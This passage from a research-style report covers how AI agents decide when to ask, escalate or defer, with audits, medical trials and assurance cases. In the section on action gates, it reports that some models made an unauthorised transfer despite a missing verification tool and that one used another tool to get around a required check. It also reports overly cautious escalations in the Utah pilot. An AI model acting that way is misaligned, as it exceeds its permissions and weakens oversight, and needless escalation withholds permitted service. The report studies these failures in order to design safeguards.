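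By the cost rule, an agent should be quicker to ask when an error would be harder to undo. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign that models do this. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Among pairs where the model had completed the legitimate version, the rates were 57.2% and 58.6%.

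Software generated both the tasks and the simulated environments. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed, so faulty tasks can explain only a small part of the shortfall. Each model attempted each task once, and another language model judged the replies, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### An audit in simulated clinics

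Asking a question is not always enough, because some cases must go to a person at once. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 400 invented episodes based on 40 scenarios. In each episode, the agent had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a person. For example, it should process a routine request for a repeat prescription, ask for the dose if it is missing, and escalate if a later message reports signs of an overactive thyroid.

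The five models were small and open, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. They were instructed to look for warning signs and told that a missed escalation does more harm than a needless one, but they still missed 32% to 97% of the necessary escalations. The largest model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the episodes without complications, but in only 78% of those with contradictory information. When a danger sign arrived after the request, the largest model escalated 84% of the time and the smallest 5%.

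Agents that failed to escalate sometimes asked for clarification instead. The largest model escalated 68% of the cases that needed it and asked for clarification in another 29%. A question is better than a wrong answer, but it could delay urgent care for a patient with chest pain.

The models' stated confidence did not help. It averaged between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule based only on confidence, the setting that performed best on the tuning data changed no decisions.

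They then added a controller outside the model. It searches the text for phrases that suggest a contradiction, missing information or a danger sign, and adds a weight for each type it finds and another for low confidence. If the total exceeds an upper threshold, the controller escalates regardless of what the model chose. If the total lies between a lower threshold and the upper one and the model chose to answer, the controller makes it ask for clarification instead.

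With the controller, missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. For the smallest model, the controller prevented 81 missed escalations out of 100 and added 34 needless escalations among 220 cases that did not need a person. For the largest, it prevented 8 and added 12. Zheng and colleagues count a missed escalation as five times as bad as a needless one, so by their measure the controller helped even the largest model. But that model's benefit disappeared when they left out episodes with more than one acceptable action.

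The controller's success also depended on wording. The detectors recognised all 30 phrases that the researchers had written to match them, but none of the phrases after they were reworded. They also produced false matches, such as matching the pattern for a numb arm to the text "pharmacy, lot number". In a real clinic, where patients describe symptoms in their own words, the controller would probably miss many more cases than in the test. The correct actions were also based on one author's policy rather than clinicians' judgement, so the audit mainly shows that models which do well on complete information can fail when the information changes.

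### Escalation as an optimal-stopping problem

These agents decide whether to ask by writing a question or choosing an action. A system can instead monitor the model while it writes and hand over the task once success looks unlikely. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which evidence arrives gradually and the decision is when to stop waiting and act.

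The system starts with the small model's usual success rate, say 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. After each step, it observes a signal such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The system has learned from earlier answers, marked right or wrong, how common each signal is in each group. If a signal is twice as common in wrong answers, the odds halve to 0.75, and the estimated chance of success falls to 43%. A second such signal lowers that chance to 27%.

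Suppose the system can only escalate now or let the small model finish. The earlier rule for a receiver that can be wrong then applies, with an extra term for the steps that escalating would save. Let b be the estimated chance that the small model's answer will be right, and q the chance that the larger model's will be. If a wrong answer costs L, escalation costs γ, and each of the n remaining steps costs κ, escalating is cheaper when

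b < q − γ/L + nκ/L

In Shaikh's simulation, L is 1, γ is 0.15, κ is 0.002 and q is 0.9. The threshold is therefore 82.8% after the first step of a 40-step answer and 75% at the end.

This rule escalates too early because it ignores what the system could learn by waiting. Suppose one step remains and b is 60%. Escalating now costs 0.15, plus 0.10 for the larger model's expected errors, or 0.25 in total. Waiting costs 0.002 and brings one more signal, which is favourable for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A favourable signal has a probability of 56% and raises b to 86%, so the system can accept the answer at an expected cost of 0.143. After an unfavourable signal, it escalates at a cost of 0.25. The total expected cost of waiting is

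0.002 + 0.56 × 0.143 + 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.192

which is less than 0.25, so the system should wait even though b is below the threshold.

To find the best rule for every step, Shaikh starts at the last step and works backwards, comparing the cost of escalating now with the expected cost of continuing and making the best choice at each later step. In the simulation, this gives thresholds of 2% to 8% until the final step, where the threshold is 75%. The simple rule escalates 62% of questions after the first token and gets 93.4% of answers right at a computing cost of 0.129 per question. The backward method gets 96.0% right at a cost of 0.111.

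Shaikh proves that the best policy has this form, with one threshold per step, under two main assumptions. The signals must be independent of each other once we know whether the answer will be right, and the larger model must be equally reliable on every question. Shaikh acknowledges that the first assumption fails for real text and the second for real models. The theorem guarantees the lowest expected cost if the estimate of b is correct, but it does not guarantee a limit on errors.

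The estimate is the weak point. In another simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of the wrong answers the same signals as right ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, so the system escalated less often when it needed more help. No threshold can correct this, because the signals don't distinguish the misleading answers from right ones.

The only test with real models used 257 short Python tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of them, and one with 7 billion solved 80.9%. The smaller model failed 97 tasks, but the larger one also failed 43 of those, so perfect escalation could not bring the total above 83.3%. The system monitored the smaller model and escalated when its estimate fell below a fixed threshold. It solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated about as many tokens as the smaller model alone. A cascade that always let the smaller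 model finish first solved 75.0% but generated 41% more tokens than the smaller model alone.

That comparison counts tokens from the larger and smaller models equally, though the larger model's tokens take more computation, and it leaves out the text that the larger model has to read. Stopping early still saves computation, but the system uses more than the token count indicates. The test also used a fixed threshold, so it provides no evidence for the backward method. The task was to write a single program, where the system can discard a partial answer without harm, but an agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

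### Guarantees for whole episodes

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *THINK SHORT, DEFER SMART, ACT, AND REPEAT*, put the check before each action. Their agent runs on a local device, such as a robot, and can pass a step to a larger model in a data centre.

At each step, the local model reasons in text about what to do. A small detector reads the model's internal state every 16 tokens and estimates whether the model has settled on an action. Once the detector's score passes a threshold, the reasoning stops and the model states its action. Before the agent acts, the system measures the model's uncertainty, which is the average improbability the model assigned to the words of that action. If the uncertainty is above a second threshold, the larger model receives the whole history and chooses the action instead.

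The operator has to choose both thresholds together because more reasoning can make a model more confident in a bad action, which no longer triggers a hand-over. Farzaneh and Simeone test a grid of threshold pairs by running episodes with each pair. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and it yields a success score and the share of steps handed over. They use Learn-then-Test to keep only the pairs that meet both a minimum success rate and a maximum hand-over rate. From those, they choose the pair that needs the least reasoning.

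This avoids the problem of adding up steps, because the test counts successes per episode, and errors within an episode can depend on each other in any way. With 90% confidence, the certified pair meets both limits on average over future episodes, provided they arise in the same way as the calibration episodes. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular episode, and it covers only what the score measures, so an episode in which a robot breaks a cup but finishes its task could still count as a success.

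The certified minimum success rates were modest: 69% for short programs, 22% for questions that require several searches, and 52% for a simulated household robot with up to six steps per task. Up to 70% of steps could go to the larger model. For the robot, the researchers calibrated on 150 episodes and tested 20 pairs of thresholds. A pair needed about 95 successes in those episodes, or 63%, to certify a rate of 52% under the exact test they used.

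On average, the method met both limits in all three tests. It used 43% to 65% less reasoning than a version that calibrated only the hand-over threshold. The calibration and test episodes came from random splits of the same collection, so the experiments don't show what happens when the tasks change.

If no pair passes, the agent falls back to working alone, with full reasoning and no hand-overs. This keeps calls to the larger model within the limit but gives no assurance about success, and that may be why every pair failed. Where errors are serious, the operator should instead set the fallback to send every step to the larger model or not start the task.

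### Gates fixed by type of action

An operator can also require a person's approval for certain actions, such as every payment or deletion, however confident the agent is. This gate works even when the agent is confidently wrong, unlike a rule based on the agent's own confidence. It also makes up for the models' failure to take more care with actions that change something. Of the 541 tools in the environments that Liu and colleagues used, 176 can change something, so a gate on all of these would let the agent use about two thirds of the tools without approval.

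The gate has to be part of the software that carries out the action, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised transfer of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Software that refuses any transfer without a record of verification would have stopped both transfers. In another task, Opus 4.7 used a different tool to get around a required check. A gate on payments therefore has to cover every tool that can move money, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands needs its own gate.

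But gating actions by type doesn't help when the agent lacks information and the action looks harmless. Suppose an agent guesses what counts as a "quick" pit stop and queries the database. The query changes no data, so no gate stops it, and if the guess is wrong, the wrong number goes into the report. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already has a tool for asking the user questions, and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but they say agents rarely use these at the right time. An operator therefore needs both gates for dangerous actions and an agent that recognises when information is missing.

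Gates also use up people's attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day that change something, and two of them are harmful, one irreversibly. A gate on all 200 produces a prompt every few minutes, and almost every prompt deserves approval. If the reviewer gets used to approving and refuses a harmful action only 30% of the time, an average of 0.7 irreversible errors get through per day. Now suppose the gate covers only the 20 irreversible actions, and the reviewer, with more time for each, refuses harmful ones 80% of the time. Then the average falls to 0.2 per day, though the other harmful action runs without a check and someone has to reverse it later.

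The refusal rates in this example are invented. Real rates depend on the people and on what the prompt shows them, so an operator has to measure them, for instance by planting test cases. The approval rate is a poor substitute, because a very high one could mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody is reading the prompts.

Automatic approval reduces prompts by letting software approve the actions it classifies as safe. If that software is another language model, it is a verifier like those discussed earlier and may miss the same problems as the agent. Fixed rules are more predictable for actions that software can recognise reliably, such as editing a file that has a backup. They are less reliable for interpreting language, as the reworded phrases in the healthcare audit showed.

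Some designs combine a gate with a check for missing information. According to Liu and colleagues, a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blocks a tool call if the instructions are incomplete, a necessary check is missing or the agent lacks authority. Depending on the reason, the system then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task to a person. This is more useful than a plain request for approval because it tells the person what is wrong. But it depends on detecting the gap first, which agents still do poorly.

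The cancelled flight shows why the timing and content of a prompt also matter. A gate on cancellations would have asked the user to approve something they had just requested, and they would probably have agreed. The problem was in the next step, the rebooking. To catch it, the prompt would have had to show the whole plan and which parts the agent had already confirmed. It would be simpler for the software to refuse the cancellation until the agent has found and held a seat on the new flight.

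## Trials of the whole system in medicine

Most of the evidence so far concerns parts of a deferring system, such as a threshold tested on stored cases or a reviewer observed in an experiment. The most direct way to learn how reliably the whole system works in use is to run it and measure what happens to the people it serves. Some of the best examples come from medicine, because clinicians already test new treatments in trials and can often find out later who was ill.

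### What replay on stored cases leaves out

Replay is a cheaper method. Researchers run the model and the deferral rule on old cases with known outcomes, and use the clinicians' original decisions for the clinicians' part. Replay puts no patient at risk, and researchers can compare hundreds of thresholds on the same cases.

However, the clinicians made those decisions under a different arrangement. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, so each knows that a colleague will also look. If software sends low-risk mammograms to only one radiologist, the low score may make that radiologist less careful, while the lack of a second reader may make them more careful. Replay assumes that neither effect matters, although the earlier experiments with mammogram readers suggest that software changes which patients they recall.

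Replay also lacks outcomes for decisions that nobody made. If the software flags a mammogram that both radiologists passed, nobody examined the woman further, and a cancer appears in the records only if someone diagnosed it later. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, dealt with this by starting from the later diagnoses. They ran an AI system on the earlier screening mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings, and two radiologists checked whether it had marked the right place. This design can show how many cancers the software might help to find if radiologists act on its marks, but not how many healthy women it would flag, because every woman in the sample had cancer.

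A randomised trial randomly assigns people to the new system or the usual one. Because the two groups are alike on average, any difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the new system as a whole, including changes in how clinicians work.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial to use AI software in a mammography screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

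In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. Because a radiologist decided every case, the trial supports this way of allocating second readers but provides no direct evidence about software that clears mammograms without a radiologist.

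The detection rates in the table come from the review *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

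An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that was diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Together they measure system risk, divided into missed cancers and false alarms.

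The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per examination, the AI group averaged about 1.1, so only a small minority of women in that group had a second reader.

The researchers checked safety before the final result was available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, meant to check that detection had not declined. Screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

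### How to read the result on interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because they show what screening missed. The trial tested non-inferiority, so it had to rule out that AI-supported screening leads to over 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just below 20%, so AI-supported screening met this criterion. But the difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, contrary to AusDoc's headline.

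The width of this interval depends on the number of interval cancers, not on the number of women. If the groups have a and b interval cancers, the approximate limits are

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. With these counts and the ratio of 0.88, the formula gives limits of 0.65 and 1.18, the same as the published ones. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. Even with over 100,000 women, the trial showed non-inferiority only because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers, whether through chance or a real benefit.

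The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Per 1,000 women in the AI group, 6.4 cancers were found at screening and 1.55 appeared between screenings, so sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval-cancer rate had been 1.76, as in the control group, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Random assignment should have made the number of existing cancers similar in both groups. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found after the follow-up period, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused illness.

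Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient through needless treatment. The review by the European Cancer Prevention Organization argues that a real benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. There were 38 interval cancers in the larger size categories with AI and 48 without. These findings are encouraging, but results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence.

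MASAI also cannot separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of helping radiologists read them. ScreenTrustCAD separated these effects. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. It prevents the software from influencing the two initial readings, but both radiologists must still read every mammogram.

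Like MASAI, studies without random assignment have found higher cancer detection rates with AI. The European review cites one with 17% more cancers detected and 34% less reading, and another with 18% more cancers detected. These studies are weaker evidence on their own because the women or radiologists may have differed between the groups, but their agreement with MASAI makes it less likely that MASAI's higher detection rate was due to chance.

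### Learning from stored decisions

CoDoC, a system for deciding when to rely on an AI model and when on clinicians, has been tested only retrospectively, on stored cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) present it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, where it learns to make this choice from past screenings for breast cancer and tuberculosis. It applies learning to defer to an existing diagnostic model, so it learns only when to use that model.

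For tuberculosis, with three of the five commercial AI systems tested, CoDoC produced 5% to 15% fewer false positives than the AI or the clinicians alone, while missing disease at the same rate. If the AI or the clinicians alone wrongly flagged 200 healthy people, CoDoC would wrongly flag 170 to 190. The reported figures include errors on the deferred cases, so they estimate system risk.

In this design, clinicians decide the deferred cases, but their decisions came from the stored data. They made those decisions without knowing that an algorithm would keep some cases and pass others to them. In real use, they would see a different mix of patients and would know that the AI had declined to decide. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, therefore describes the medical setting as hypothetical. The paper starts from the premise that AI systems' impressive test results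 don't accurately reflect the effect of using them in a clinic, and this applies to CoDoC's results too until someone tests it there.

Replay is still a good way to choose between designs before a trial. If CoDoC had failed to reduce errors even with the clinicians' stored decisions, there would have been little reason to test it on patients.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays automatically

Some software writes the reports for chest X-rays that look clearly normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. This gives it more responsibility than the software in MASAI. A common way to test it is to run it on stored X-rays and count the abnormal ones it would have cleared.

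The same errors can look rare or common depending on the measure. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the software clears 1,200 images, of which 6 are abnormal. The software passes the other 5,994 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, so a study could report that it catches 99.9% of them. But the selective risk is 0.5%, meaning that one in 200 patients with an automatic report gets a wrong one. The accepted-error risk, which counts the same 6 errors against all 10,000 X-rays, is 0.06%.

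None of these figures includes the radiologists' errors on the remaining 8,800 images. If they miss 3% of the abnormal ones, that is about 180 patients, thirty times as many as the software misses. The new arrangement could change this number in either direction. Radiologists would have more time per image, and 68% of their images would be abnormal instead of 60%, which might make them more alert. But they might also find it tiring to read only difficult images. If their miss rate rose from 3.0% to 3.1%, they would miss about six more patients, as many as the software misses. Replaying the cases with stored radiologists' reports could not detect such a change. A trial that counted missed disease among all 10,000 patients would include it, but measuring a change this small would require a very large trial.

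### Utah's prescription pilot

Some deployments start without a randomised trial. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties had signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the label with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start or change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. If the information conflicts or the case looks complex, the system must escalate the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask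 for a physician's review.

Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision afterwards. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its list of benchmarks gives no minimum values. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase.

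The case for starting the pilot rested partly on a comparison of Doctronic's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. According to the proposal in the agreement, their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. But those consultations involved diagnosing and treating new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The state refused, saying that a physician was still checking every renewal.

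The state has since published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that is six or seven renewals that a physician would not yet have approved and about nine overly cautious escalations.

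Because physicians check everything in this phase, the figure of six or seven estimates accepted-error risk without exposing patients to the errors, which is a strength of the staged design. However, the standard of correctness is a physician's opinion, and physicians sometimes disagree. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

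Some of the disagreements still look like more than differences of opinion. According to a summary on Human Progress, at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals, so both disagreed in the other 3%. If each physician had an independent 91% chance of agreeing, both would have disagreed in only 0.8% of cases. The difference suggests that their doubts were concentrated on the same renewals.

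The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review. If the results covered all 250 patients in the first phase, with one request each, the 9% disagreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%.

The most serious gap is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that dispensing records lack recent test results and may not show a new diagnosis, such as kidney disease. If the patient doesn't mention the disease either, the AI and the physician can both approve a harmful renewal. The pilot counts this shared error as an agreement, and only the patient's later health would reveal it.

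The Office replies that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists supply emergency refills based on dispensing history alone, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. These are good reasons to compare the AI with current practice rather than with an ideal physician. But the pilot has no control group, so it cannot show whether the AI or current practice is safer. About three months after the launch, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

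Utah has since applied the staged approach to other services. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a Nolla Health pilot in which AI prescribes eight topical acne medicines. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, which makes them more independent than those in the first five months of the Doctronic pilot.

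### Rare harms

Trials and staged pilots can provide little evidence about very rare harms. If renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance that none of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases would be seriously harmed. If none were, the true rate could still be as high as one in 420, at 95% confidence.

Sampling in the third phase would find such cases slowly. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 10% of them, they would find a serious error of this kind about once every ten months. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal some sooner, but a patient may not connect an illness with a renewal. Smaller samples are easier to justify for acne creams, whose main side effects are redness and dryness.

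Comparing two rates of a rare outcome takes far more people. If the two kinds of screening are in fact equal, a trial would need about 3,200 interval cancers per group to rule out a 5% increase in them, by the formula above. At the rate in MASAI's standard group, that means about 1.8 million women per group, and the trial would still have only about a 50% chance of ruling out the increase.

A trial can be smaller if it randomises only the cases that the rule would escalate. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. Those who agreed to take part were randomly assigned to have an additional MRI scan or not. Cancers should be more common in this group, so the trial needs fewer participants to measure the effect of escalation.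 But it provides no information about cancers among women with low scores, whom the system never escalates.

### One version in one setting

A trial's result also applies most directly to the system and setting it tested. MASAI compared one software product with double reading in Sweden. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading to eliminate. The software might still help radiologists there find cancers, but MASAI did not compare it with a single reader. In Utah, patients choose to use the AI service, and the Office acknowledges that they may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

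The system can change while evidence about it is still being collected. In May 2026, the Office proposed that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. Any sign of bleeding would lead to escalation. These changes should make the service safer, but they would also change which cases reach a physician, so the agreement rate from the first five months would describe the system under its earlier rules.

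Vendors also update the model itself. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned, according to TechTarget, that once customers have accepted an AI tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. MASAI's final results were published almost five years after the first woman enrolled, partly because interval cancers take two years to appear. A product built on a language model could go through many versions in that time. The operator can freeze the version during the trial, which may leave patients with an outdated model, or accept updates and then show that the earlier evidence still applies.

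## The assurance case, and keeping it valid in use

A careful operator ends up with several kinds of evidence: a bound on the model's error rate, results from planted test cases, records of waiting times and perhaps a trial. An assurance case joins them in one argument. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence consists of observations that justify some of these claims. The argument builds up to a top claim in steps, each of which derives one claim from smaller claims or directly from evidence.

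An error count, a proof about a piece of software and an expert's opinion cannot be averaged, so the argument has to specify what each contributes. *Assurance 2.0*, the method Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, does this partly by carrying confidence upwards from the evidence to the top claim. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), it also uses defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim. Someone has to look for defeaters and either answer them or weaken the claim.

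The writer of an assurance case first has to decide what system it covers. "What is the system?" is the first of four questions in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). Many serious accidents happen because nobody foresaw how the components would interact, even though each component met its own requirements. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, observe that assurance often concentrates on technical criteria such as overall performance and neglects the people and organisations around the technology. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* introduces the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, which is one attempt to cover both in a single safety case. For a deferring system, the system boundary has to include at least the reviewer, the queue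 and the information the reviewer sees.

### A case for the 1,000-case example

Suppose the top claim is that at most 8% of future cases will end in a wrong or late result. The example had 63 failures in 1,000 cases, including late decisions, which gives a 95% upper bound of 7.7% on the failure rate. This count supports the claim directly if the operator froze the whole system before the test and drew the cases at random from real use.

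However, the count does not show which changes would make the claim false. To show that, the assurance case needs five premises: accepted cases are rarely wrong, the model passes on the risky cases, the receivers decide them well and in time, the stages do not fail together, and conditions stay as they were in the test. Adding separate bounds on wrong acceptances, wrong reviews and late reviews would give a total of about 10%, which is looser than the direct count but shows where the failures come from.

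The evidence on accepted cases is the 16 errors in 800, which gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the error rate if the operator fixed the threshold beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a bound requires test cases that match real use and a correct way to tell success from failure, and that typical benchmarking of AI systems doesn't meet this standard. Even with a perfect test, an average can hide a badly served group, as in the earlier example with two groups of patients. The operator can make the claim for each group separately, but this takes more labels and leaves doubt about any group that nobody thought to separate.

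A system can also have a low error rate and still accept the few cases that could do the most damage, so the assurance case needs separate evidence that these reach a person. Gathering that evidence starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In HAZOP, an established method, analysts go through a system's outputs and consider what might happen if each were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, analysts may also need to consider what happens if an output is a lie or is biased. The operator can then collect cases of each hazard and count how many the system hands to a person. If it hands over all of 59 randomly drawn risky cases, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such cases.

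The main objection is that a rule based on confidence never escalates a confident error. A fixed rule that escalates certain types of case avoids this only if the software recognises the type, and the phrase detectors in the simulated clinics failed to do so when the wording changed. Test cases therefore need to come from real use where possible, and even then they cover only the listed hazards.

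The receivers made 30 wrong decisions out of 200, and 20 decisions came too late. A 15% error rate is hardly good in itself, and it justifies deferring only because the model would have made 60 errors on the same cases, according to the earlier comparison. The strongest objection to this evidence is that reviewers may work differently when they are busy, when errors are rare or when nobody is testing them. Planted cases on an ordinary working day partly answer this objection, but they don't show how reviewers perform in an hour busier than any in the test.

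Reviewers can also have an outdated understanding of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the 1989 crash of a Boeing 737-400 at Kegworth in England, which killed 47 people. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the plane, in which the right engine supplied the cabin air, so they shut down the right engine, although several instruments correctly indicated a problem in the left one. A reviewer who learned a model's weak points before an update could make a similar mistake.

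The premises about accepted cases and receivers do not assume that failures are independent, because the sum of errors counts each case once. Independence matters if the operator adds a checker for the 800 accepted answers and claims that it cuts the 16 errors to 0.8. That claim needs evidence from testing both stages together on the same cases. Bloomfield and Rushby object that no feasible test can establish independence to the level that critical systems need, and that some circumstances are hard for every component. Both stages can also fail because of something outside them, such as the incomplete records in Utah's prescription pilot.

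Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that in systems of several agents, those built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. They conclude that a system can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. An operator can avoid most of the problem by claiming only the number of joint failures measured in a test, with its margin of error. In the earlier example of a checker with a blind spot, that would mean claiming 8.4 remaining errors instead of 0.8.

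Tests before launch cannot establish that conditions will stay the same. Evidence for that premise has to come from monitoring during use, so an assurance case is never finished while the system is running.

### Gaps that more testing does not close

Some doubts have causes other than a shortage of data. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that engineers must close gaps in the assurance of autonomous AI systems to bring it up to the level of conventional safety-critical systems. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and propose extensions to existing methods, but they expect these extensions to only partly reduce the gaps, even in combination.

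*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes two gaps that also occur in deferring systems. One, the semantic gap, arises when nobody can completely specify what the system is meant to do. Content moderation has this gap because its guidelines are vague. If a panel's majority opinion defines the 46 errors, the assurance case's top claim should be about disagreement with that panel.

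A responsibility gap arises when the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible for harm are absent. Suppose a reviewer has three minutes per case, sees a confident wrong answer from the model and approves it. The organisation records the reviewer as the person who decided, but the reviewer may not have had a fair chance to catch the error. A lower error rate would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is responsible for them. The assurance case should also state who is responsible for the staffing, the threshold and the screen.

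### Relying on a guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the word "assured" for systems whose harmful failures are very rare, for instance at most one in a million demands. Testing alone can't establish rates much lower than that. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. Showing a failure rate of one per billion hours, as commercial aircraft require, would take about 115,000 years of testing.

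Aircraft engineers get around this by studying the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if that analysis makes the engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, a test without failures justifies expecting ten times as many further failure-free hours as the test lasted. This approach does not work for a neural network, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough to have that confidence. It also does not work for the system with 1,000 cases, which has already made 46 errors.

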